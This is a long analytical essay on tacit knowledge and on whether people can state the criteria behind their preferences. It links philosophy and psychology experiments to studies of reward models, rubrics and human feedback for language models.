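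Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, although Polanyi gave a formula for it: a rider who leans by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Riders can't use the formula on the road because they would fall before they had worked out the radius. Collins suggests that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a beginner would fall slowly enough to balance by looking up the instructions. Similarly, many skilled touch typists can't draw the layout of the keyboard, though their fingers find every key.

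Collins holds that science could in principle describe somatic knowledge, even where nobody could act on the description. If s were of this kind, a researcher might find that it is an intricate relation between the rhythm of a letter and the order in which it mentions things. A program could then check for s, but the reader, shown the formula, might not recognise it as what they had been responding to.

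Thornton objects that this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of it. The formula describes balancing, and a robot that used it would not make any cyclist's knowledge less tacit. This seems right about knowledge, but an assistant choosing letters for the reader has to reproduce the reader's rankings. A correct description of the task is enough for that, whatever the reader knows.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. Balancing a bicycle takes the same skill everywhere, but riding in traffic also requires knowing when to catch a driver's eye, and the conventions for that differ between Amsterdam, London and Delhi. The proper distance from a stranger on the pavement depends on the country, the hour, the crowd and the sex of both people. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far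 a finished loaf may depart from the ideal. Judging a condolence letter is similar, because what strikes readers as gushing varies between countries and generations. Standards also shifted among the voters who grew less tolerant of the same language models within months.

To test whether anyone could write such knowledge down, Collins adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. He imagines a table that contains every possible question and answer in English, up to a combined length of 200 characters. A keyboard offers about 100 characters, so there are 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings to sort through, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if someone managed to build the table, it would capture English only at one moment. Answers from a room built in the 1940s would sound archaic today, and if a person kept the table up to date, all the social understanding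 would lie with that person. Collins concludes that collective knowledge can't be made explicit by any means now foreseeable, though he allows that some genius may prove him wrong.

Collins also wrote that no one could imagine how to build machines that handle such judgments, but machines now handle some of them. Language models repair badly scrambled text, one of his main examples of a human ability, and adjust their tone to the reader. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. These systems learned from huge records of what people had written and done, without their designers writing down the social rules. One of the four meanings Collins gives to "explicit" is that a machine can carry out the task. In that sense, part of collective knowledge has become explicit without anyone putting it into words. His point about the 1940s room still applies, since a model trained once on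 a fixed body of text will also become outdated.

Collins holds that this knowledge belongs to the group and that individuals depend on the group for it. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, replies that how individuals understand and interpret one another can explain the same facts without a collective owner. If Turner is right, members of one society may hold somewhat different versions of its conventions, and even an up-to-date list of those conventions would fit some members better than others.

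### Words such as "graceful" and "kind"

Unlike these arguments, Frank Sibley's depends on what the person is judging. "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) argues that no list of non-aesthetic conditions is ever sufficient for something to be graceful. Anyone with normal eyesight, hearing and intelligence can detect non-aesthetic features, such as being pale, slender or curved. Noticing aesthetic features, such as being graceful, delicate or garish, takes some taste.

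Sibley contrasted aesthetic words such as "delicate" with "intelligent". Being quick to master facts or good at solving problems can only count towards intelligence, never against it, and a person with enough such abilities must be intelligent. But one vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, while another that fits the same description is insipid. In Sibley's view, non-aesthetic features can rule out an aesthetic word, since a picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, but they never guarantee that one applies.

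Sibley held that grace depends on line and colour, so a small change in a line can destroy it, and two drawings that are exactly alike will be equally graceful. In one sense, a complete description is therefore sufficient. A digital picture a thousand pixels wide and high is a list of three million numbers, and for a given viewer in a given setting those numbers determine whether it looks graceful, but nobody could tell by reading them. Sibley's claim is about general conditions that a person could check without looking at the picture, and those are the conditions a rubric needs.

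Peter Kivy replied in *Speaking of Art* (1973) that some words in the critic's vocabulary, such as "unified", do have sufficient conditions. Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) raises a different difficulty. Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, moulded into hills and valleys. People used to these would find Picasso's flat picture cold or lifeless, where others find it violent. So the same visible features can support different aesthetic judgments, depending on what kind of work viewers think they are seeing. A list restricted to colours and shapes would leave out the kind of work, although that is easy to name. Some failures of the kind Sibley described may therefore come from leaving out context, and a longer list could repair them.

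John McDowell made a similar claim about ethics in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that however carefully someone tried to reduce their idea of how to live to a set of rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of virtue. On this view, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity, acquired through upbringing, to what situations require.

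McDowell supports this with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing the pupil had written ruled this out. Even in arithmetic, McDowell says, people's confidence that others will go on as they do rests on shared responses, not on a formula that forces each step. So even if kindness has no formula, that doesn't make judgments of kindness arbitrary.

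The "add 2" example shows that judgment can be orderly without being mechanical. But "add 2" is itself a rule, so the example can't show that kindness has no rule. For that claim, McDowell relies mainly on how implausible it seems that a mature moral outlook would fit into a code. Many people will share that impression, but it leaves open how closely a code could match such an outlook.

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell added that the things an evaluative concept covers may have nothing in common when described without evaluation. Asking a widow how her husband died can be tactless, and so can avoiding the subject, making a joke or falling silent. An outsider who didn't share the concept of tactlessness could collect a long list of examples and still be unable to predict the next one. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in tact unless they also differ in some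 other way, but he argues that the descriptive features of tactless acts need not form a recognisable kind.

### The argument that some pattern must exist

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn evaluative words from a finite number of cases, then apply them to new cases in ways that others mostly understand and often agree with. If the cases had nothing in common at the descriptive level, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their agreement about new cases would be a coincidence. So the cases must share a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can state it.

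Suppose a learner sees six of the eight possible condolence letters, each marked good or bad, and has to predict the mark on a seventh. There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mark eight letters. The six known marks leave four of these possible, and the seventh letter is good in two and bad in two. If all 256 ways were equally likely to begin with, the six examples wouldn't help the learner predict the seventh. The same is true for any number of features, as long as the combination is new to the learner. A learner can beat chance on new combinations only if some ways of marking are more likely than others and its guesses favor those.

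People identify new cases of tactlessness or cruelty better than chance, so these concepts very likely have some pattern. But the pattern need not be short or have a name. For example, 128 numbers can capture the pattern in faces, but no one has words for those numbers.

The pattern may involve the people judging as well as the things they judge. Perhaps all tactless remarks would hurt someone of ordinary sensitivity in the listener's position. This common factor is easy to state, but to use it someone has to predict who would be hurt and by what. A child learning the word can draw on their own human feelings to do this. A description of the pattern for someone without those feelings might have to include a good deal of human psychology. It could therefore be long, even though children learn the word from a few dozen examples.

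McDowell can therefore accept that there is a pattern while maintaining that only people who share the concept can see it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith want a pattern that holds in descriptive terms, whether or not the observer shares the concept. This difference matters more for rubrics, which have to give a grader something to look for, than for a reward model, which needs enough examples and a suitable way of generalising from them.

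In "Shapelessness in Context" (2014), Pekka Väyrynen argues that factors not specific to evaluation explain why evaluative words seem impossible to capture in descriptions. For example, tall children, tall buildings and tall waves share no range of heights, because the standard for "tall" changes with the comparison, yet nobody thinks height is impossible to describe. If much of the variation in what counts as "tactful" also comes from changing standards, a rubric that states the standard for each setting could capture much of it.

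### Carmita Wood and a missing word

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a case in which the obstacle was a gap in the shared vocabulary. Carmita Wood worked for eight years in Cornell's nuclear physics department. An eminent professor deliberately brushed against her breasts and, at a Christmas party, cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She started taking the stairs to avoid him, and the stress gave her neck and back pain. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to state on the form why she had left. She wrote "personal reasons", and the authorities rejected her claim.

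In 1975 Wood told her story to a group of women at Cornell and found that they had similar ones. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted something that would cover subtle as well as blatant behaviour. Someone suggested "harassment". By 1980 the US agency for equal employment had issued guidelines on sexual harassment, and in 1986 the Supreme Court recognised it as a form of sex discrimination.

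Fricker calls what happened to Wood hermeneutical injustice. Women had too little say in shaping their society's shared concepts, so an important part of their experience was hard to understand and communicate. The professor also had no word for his conduct, but lacking one did not harm him.

Rebecca Mason objected in "Two Kinds of Unknowing" (2011) that this account underestimates the women. They recognised one another's stories before anyone had coined the phrase, which suggests that they understood well enough what men were doing to them. On this view, the rest of society was not equipped to understand them. Either way, Wood clearly wanted the professor to stop, and she went to some trouble to keep away from him. But she lacked a short phrase that would make an official see that her reason was of a familiar and serious kind.

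The new phrase used two old words, and plain English could already describe each incident. The phrase helped by grouping incidents that people had treated as separate, so that a woman could report one without explaining from scratch why it mattered. Officials and courts still have to judge which conduct is unwelcome or serious enough to count, as Ryle would have expected. We also can't tell from this case how often coining a word will work, because failed searches for a word produce no famous phrase, and so nearly all the known examples are successes.

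### Unsaid, unsayable and unlearnable

The claim that people can't say what they want can mean three things. A person may not have put what they want into words yet. There may be no description of usable length that would let others recognise it in new cases. Or others may be unable to learn it from examples, however many of the person's choices they collect.

The first claim follows from nearly all the arguments above, and is the least controversial. The table gives their bearing on the other two.

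| Argument | Can it be said? | Can it be learned from examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Polanyi on attention | Not while the person is relying on the clues; perhaps afterwards | Yes, as with faces |
| Ryle on applying rules | Yes in principle, but the words do not supply the skill | Yes, with practice and correction |
| Collins on relational knowledge | Yes, one piece at a time | Often, by watching |
| Collins on somatic knowledge | Yes in principle, though people may be unable to use the description | Yes, with practice |
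| Collins on collective knowledge | Not by any foreseeable means | Yes, but the examples go out of date |
| Sibley on aesthetic concepts | Not as sufficient conditions in non-aesthetic terms | Yes, by looking with a critic's guidance |
| McDowell on virtue | Not as a complete code | Yes, through upbringing |
| Fricker on Wood | Yes, once someone coins the phrase | Yes, since the women recognised one another's cases |

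Only Sibley, McDowell and Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge directly support the second claim, each in a restricted form. Sibley rules out definitions in non-aesthetic terms, but a rubric may use the word "graceful" itself if its graders know what the word means. McDowell rules out a complete code, but his argument allows a code that gets most cases right. Collins rules out a permanent description of a changing practice, but people can revise their descriptions.

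None of them defends the third claim. Most of these philosophers say that people learn what they can't state from examples, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith build their argument on this. The third claim is also not simply a stronger version of the second. An ordinary cipher is easy to state in full, key included, but hardly anyone could work it out from encrypted messages. Faces are easy to learn from examples but hard to describe. A model trained on a person's choices may therefore still learn a preference the person can't describe, provided that the person chooses consistently and the examples cover the kinds of case in which the model will have to choose.

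## What happens when people are asked to state their criteria

Psychologists have asked people why they made certain choices and compared the answers with what actually influenced them. People often name the wrong reasons, and looking for reasons can change what they choose.

### Reasons that did not drive the choice

In the best-known experiment, described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

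Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause rather than recalling how they decided. Sheerness is a plausible reason for liking stockings, unlike their position on the table. People also credit plausible causes that had no effect. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read the passage said it had increased it.

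Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this explanation by giving women a file on a job applicant. They varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each participant rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. These reports correlated with the facts' real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Observers who had only a short description of each fact did about as well as the participants on all four. Both groups apparently relied on common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent or likeable, so their answers were accurate only when those beliefs were.

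This evidence has problems. Each correlation rests on five averages, and no participant saw the file both with and without the coffee, so none could compare her reactions. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Wilson later admitted that the 1977 claims went too far, according to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*.

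The stockings result matters less for writing a list of criteria than it seems to. Shoppers who learned that position had influenced their choice would hardly want an assistant to buy whatever lay furthest to the right, so they lose nothing by leaving position off the list. The reasons shoppers invent could do more harm, because an assistant would act on them.

People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and Tärning, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked one. The researchers then secretly switched the samples before asking shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam had been replaced with bitter grapefruit.

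### When every attribute has a name

More recent studies have tested whether people know how much weight they give to each attribute in a list. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported the weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

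Some participants had an easy task because they had based their choices on one attribute, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Nisbett and Wilson's participants had done no better than observers. Morris and colleagues attribute some of the earlier failures to researchers' assumption that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40 per cent of their own participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts.

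People were less accurate about their shortcuts than about their weights. The standardised slope relating reported to estimated use of each shortcut was between 0.22 and 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. So people may know what matters to them better than they know how they combine those considerations, although shortcuts may also be harder to infer from choices.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about choosing schools. In their first study, 191 people each made 14 choices among sets of three hypothetical high schools, described by seven attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.52. For simulated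 choosers who followed the stated weights exactly, it was 0.79, so measurement error explains only part of the gap between stated and inferred weights. Across four studies, the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16 to 21 per cent of decisions.

The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues compare how much different attributes matter to the same person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compare how much the same attribute matters to different people. A parent may know that they care more about graduation rates than about test scores without knowing whether they care more about graduation rates than other parents do.

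In both sets of studies, people chose between options described in tables of named attributes, so no unnamed quality could affect their choices. If the letter reader had to choose from a table giving only warmth and brevity, they might report those two weights accurately, but nobody would learn about s.

### Giving reasons can change the choice

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. *Consumer Reports* magazine had already ranked these among 45 jams, using seven trained tasters who rated each jam on 16 characteristics such as sweetness and aroma. The five jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the experiment by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. Afterwards, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote why they had chosen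 their university major. Then everyone rated the jams from 1 to 9.

The ratings of students who had written about their major correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, which people then use to choose. The letter reader could make the same mistake. If asked for reasons before choosing, they would think about warmth and brevity, and might then pick letter A when they would otherwise have picked B.

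In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is close to filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Rating every attribute also made students distinguish less between the courses.

But agreement with experts is an odd measure of how well people know their own preferences, because a student who likes a cheap, sugary jam is not making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better measure, people's later satisfaction with their choice. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home picked a different kind of poster than students who did not, and were less happy with it three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues accept that a changed attitude is not in itself harmful and might even be better informed.

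The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises two more problems with the jam study. Students' written reasons closely matched their later ratings, so they knew what they were basing their ratings on, even if the experts valued other things. Most students also gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when they may have forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but if the delay caused most of the effect, better note-taking would prevent it. The essay also describes an experiment with almost 400 people that found no support for a related but broader theory that people choose better when distracted than when they deliberate.

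So asking for reasons may sometimes distort preferences, especially for things people rarely describe, but the jam result is too small to show how often. Anyone collecting both preferences and criteria can reduce the risk by asking for preferences first.

### Nine experts and their stated criteria

Asking people for their criteria after they have made their judgments also has a drawback, as a study of experts illustrates. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that nine experts gave to business proposals generated by AI systems from patents. Three of the experts came from language technology research and six from the IT industry. They scored proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later answered a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each dimension, and their reasoning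 about several example proposals.

The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, imitate each expert. Their main method was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights in a model to add new knowledge while protecting its existing knowledge. They made the edits using a few of each expert's examples and varied how much of the questionnaire they included. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The table gives averages across the nine experts.

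| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no information about the expert | 16.1% |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
| Editing with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing with background, criteria and reasoning | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on the expert's scores | 33.3% |

Adding stated criteria to the background raised accuracy by 2.0 points for one expert, made no difference for another, and lowered it by 0.8 to 13.3 points for the other seven. When the experts' reasoning was added as well, accuracy was lower than with background alone for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which their written criteria don't convey.

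The paper also considers another explanation, the timing of the questionnaire. The experts described their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, or describing standards that had changed since the scoring. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 per cent rose and 25 per cent fell by a point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. But if experts match their own earlier scores less than half the time, a model could not match them much more often, even with a perfect description of their criteria.

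The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria. Ryle's chess player could recite every maxim and still play badly, and a model of this size might likewise fail to apply a sentence about how to judge market size. Much stronger models now exist, and Lin and colleagues did not try the simplest approach, putting the criteria in the prompt. Rubrics that people write for a particular task help model judges, as later sections describe.

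AlphaEdit may also be poorly suited to this task. It was designed to insert facts, such as who holds an office, whereas a scoring criterion is closer to a procedure that the model has to carry out on each new proposal. A longer description may also produce a worse edit. Giving the model another expert's criteria would test this. If accuracy fell just as far, the drop would be evidence about the editing method, not about what experts can put into words.

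It is also unclear whether the fall in accuracy is real. Accuracy changed for eight experts, falling for seven and rising for one. If criteria made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of between 43 and 148 scores per expert. If the sets were that size, six of the seven falls amount to three scores or fewer, and only the 13.3-point fall, which amounts to eight scores out of 60, is large.

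Accuracy varied widely between dimensions, averaging 36.4 per cent across experts and edits for technical validity but only 4.1 per cent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to judgments that need outside knowledge or involve values. But random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10 per cent of the time, so a model that scores 4 per cent is probably giving marks that are consistently too high or too low. An expert could correct that without any tacit knowledge, by saying "I rarely give more than a 3".

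The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that expertise is hard to describe. But it does show that collecting people's written criteria won't necessarily make a model judge more as they do.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?*, the 2024 paper that introduced the term "criteria drift", studied nine developers who could revise their criteria as they worked. The researchers recruited them through a Twitter post and gave each up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen. Each developer had 100 outputs from the name-extraction task and could start by writing criteria, asking a language model to suggest some, or grading a few outputs. They then marked outputs good or bad while EvalGen wrote automatic checks for each criterion and kept those that agreed best with the marks.

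Seven developers started with criteria and two started by grading. Both who graded first found it useful, and one said that grading had turned up rules missing from the prompt. Another developer, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The paper describes a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

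The developers' marks did not always reflect their preferences either. One developer twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, despite not believing it was bad. When asked whether the final checks agreed with their grades, the nine developers gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

Even so, stating criteria was useful. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, much as Bond, Carlson and Keeney's students recognised objectives they had failed to list. In a separate test on 100 product descriptions, the researchers compared EvalGen, using criteria they had chosen themselves, with a fully automatic system. EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49 per cent. Both systems wrongly rejected 39 per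 cent of the good ones. On a set of medical summaries, the two systems performed equally well.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raised the question of whether such changes to criteria are discoveries or just fit the criteria to the outputs at hand. The developers' behaviour supports both readings. One developer noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable, which the original criterion had left open. But the two developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may only have lowered their standards to what the model could produce.

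The outputs people see can influence the criteria they state without changing what they prefer, so this influence doesn't show that people are making up criteria as they go. If every draft the letter reader sees has property s, the reader has no occasion to notice it. The first draft without s will seem wrong, and the reader may try to add a criterion. The reader would have preferred letters with s all along, but what they could report depended on which drafts they had seen.

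The distinction matters when developers replace the model. Criteria that people have discovered should still apply to the new model's outputs, but criteria fitted to the old model's failings may be too lenient or may check for errors that no longer occur. To find out which kind they have, developers could show similar groups of people outputs from different models, then have everyone grade the same new set. If the grades depended on which model's outputs people had seen first, that would suggest the criteria were fitted to that model.

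### Which shortfall the experiments reveal

The studies of homes, films and schools are evidence that people cannot fully state the rule they use to combine concepts. The experimenters supplied every concept, so errors in the stated weights or shortcuts can't come from a missing word. The job-applicant experiment is evidence of the same problem, since attractiveness and spilled coffee are easy to name. The stockings experiment fits none of the four shortfalls well, because position influenced the shoppers but was not something they wanted.

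It is harder to tell whether the students in the jam study lacked words for what they liked, or had words for everything they tasted and gave some of it too much weight. The trained tasters used 16 characteristics, and a student with only "sweet" and "lumpy" would have lacked some of the concepts needed to describe the jams or had only coarse ones. In the course study, students had a list of attributes to rate, and rating them still moved their choices away from expert opinion, which makes weighting the more likely problem.

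Criteria drift is evidence that people's criteria change, and the disagreement over hashtags is evidence that a concept was too coarse. The business experts' rescoring suggests either that their criteria changed too or that they scored inconsistently. The drop in accuracy when Lin and colleagues added stated criteria could have come from any of the four shortfalls or from the editing method.

None of these experiments isolates a missing concept like s. To do that, a researcher would have to find options that match on every quality people can name, and show that people still choose consistently between them.

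## How much of people's choices named features explain

Matching options on every quality that has a name is hard, but a cruder test needs only a large collection of recorded choices. Researchers predict the choices from named features, predict them again with a model that can use anything in the text, and compare how far each method improves on guessing. With AUC as the measure, the calculation is

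share explained = (AUC of named features − 0.5) / (AUC of unrestricted model − 0.5)

When the letter reader keeps three of the eight letters, warmth and brevity predict which ones with an AUC of 0.70. Chance is 0.50 and a model that had learned s would reach 1, so the two named features account for 0.20 of a possible 0.50, or 40 per cent. The same calculation with pairwise accuracy (74 per cent against 100) gives 48 per cent, so the share explained depends on the measure as well as on the list of features.

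### From pairs of responses to named features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied this test to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Their method finds features first and names them afterwards, rather than starting from a list written in advance.

The researchers subtract the embedding of one response from the embedding of the other. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers, and the result describes how the responses differ in a form nobody can read. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a dense list of numbers using a few active features from a larger set. Here the network reconstructs the differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the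 second does.

This step doesn't use anyone's choices, so the features describe how the responses vary, whether or not people care about those differences. If every response had the same feature, no comparison could reveal that people want it. The features therefore depend heavily on where the responses come from, as two of the datasets show. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses expressing diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment.

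To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which its value is high and writes a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits each description better. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these marks and the feature's values "fidelity". They keep the description with the highest fidelity and exclude the feature from later analyses if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

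A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the odds that people choose a response, holding length constant. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowers the predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. These are correlations, so people may have been responding to something else that tends to appear with a feature.

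### About two-thirds of the gain

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and reported AUCs for five. Their unrestricted model was a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. They also predicted choices from all 1,536 numbers in the embedding differences.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
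|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The paper's headline figure of 67 per cent is the mean of the five percentages in the last column. Dividing the features' mean gain (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) instead gives about 65 per cent. This second method gives more weight to datasets where the reward model gains most over guessing. The features did worst on the two datasets where that gain was largest, Reddit and HH-RLHF. The range from 30 to 93 per cent matters more than the choice of average. A high share can also mean that the reward model learned little. On LMArena, the reward model barely beat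 the full embedding.

Most of the shortfall arose before the autoencoder reduced the embedding to 32 features. The features trailed the reward model by 0.094 on average, and the full embedding trailed it by 0.063. The researchers also varied the number of features from 16 to 128, and larger sets predicted choices no better. This was so even though, on Community Alignment, the set of 128 included 72 distinct features, compared with 24 in the standard set.

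Short lists of features, most of which people can name at least roughly, explain two-thirds of what reward models can predict. This doesn't show that words explain as much, because the regression used the features' numerical values rather than their descriptions, and on average only 19.6 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity check.

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained in writing why they preferred a response, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations as a separate check. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4 per cent of explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. The high rate for random features suggests that many explanations and feature descriptions are general enough to match by chance. The judge also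 ignored direction, so an annotator's praise for a response that discussed AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

Some annotators gave explanations that did not match the most active feature. One chose a plot outline because it was the most structured, but the most active feature was about time management. Another liked a response for bringing up the widest range of interesting content, but the most active feature was about arts and creative expression. People often name the wrong reasons for their choices, so these reasons may not have driven the choices, but they do show that a feature missing from the list can still have a name.

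### Criteria written out in words

Rubrics test words more directly, because a judge model has to apply the text itself. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method OpenAI researchers developed to find a rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second, fixed model uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write rubrics that bring the second model's probabilities closer to the reward model's. The researchers also rewrite the first model's instructions to include what worked in earlier attempts.

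They ran ARGO on reward models for two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, compared with about 64 per cent for rubrics trained on the users' own choices.

The 76 per cent is a rate of agreement with the reward model, not the share of human choices that a rubric can predict. Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy this way and don't give another definition for this comparison. If the same definition applies to both figures, both measure agreement with a model of people rather than with people, and the rubrics trained on raw choices were at a disadvantage because they were tested against a target they hadn't trained on. If each figure instead uses its own kind of label, the gap shows that the reward model is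 easier to imitate than its users. The researchers' explanation, that the reward model smooths over noise in people's choices, could apply in either case.

If 76 per cent is agreement with the reward model, noise in human judgment can't directly explain the other 24 per cent, because the reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Those disagreements might arise because the rubric omits something, the judge misapplies it, or the reward model scores the two responses almost equally.

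The rubrics also changed form as accuracy improved. For the experts, early rubrics had strict rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for a response with invented references. Rubrics from the middle of training gave explicit weights, such as 30 per cent for fulfilling the task and 20 per cent for accuracy. Later ones dropped most of these rules and weights. So the most accurate rubrics named the considerations but mostly left the judge to weigh them against each other, using whatever it had already learned about good answers.

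To find out how much the words add, one has to know how well the same judge does without them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, made this comparison. In constitutional AI, developers write principles for a model to use when it gives feedback on responses. The inverse method starts with recorded choices and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

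1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. The method keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the recorded choice.
5. The principles with the best records form the "constitution", usually five in all.

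Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 human comparisons and tested them on 65 others, repeating this six times. GPT-4o agreed with people 68.5 per cent of the time with the principles and 72.6 per cent without them. Even its best run with the principles fell just short of its average without them. A reward model fine-tuned on the same small training sets reached 69.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the principles focused GPT-4o on a compressed list when it already had a more detailed model of people's preferences.

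When the researchers reversed every recorded choice, GPT-4o's agreement was 26.9 per cent without principles and 66.4 per cent with them, so the principles conveyed some information. But reversing GPT-4o's unaided choices gave 72.3 per cent agreement. The five sentences of principles therefore conveyed less about these preferences than the model had already learned in training. The method works better when preferences follow a short list of rules. On artificial data built from three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, principles raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement from 37.8 to 86.7 per cent, although the researchers tested the principles on the same examples used to produce them.

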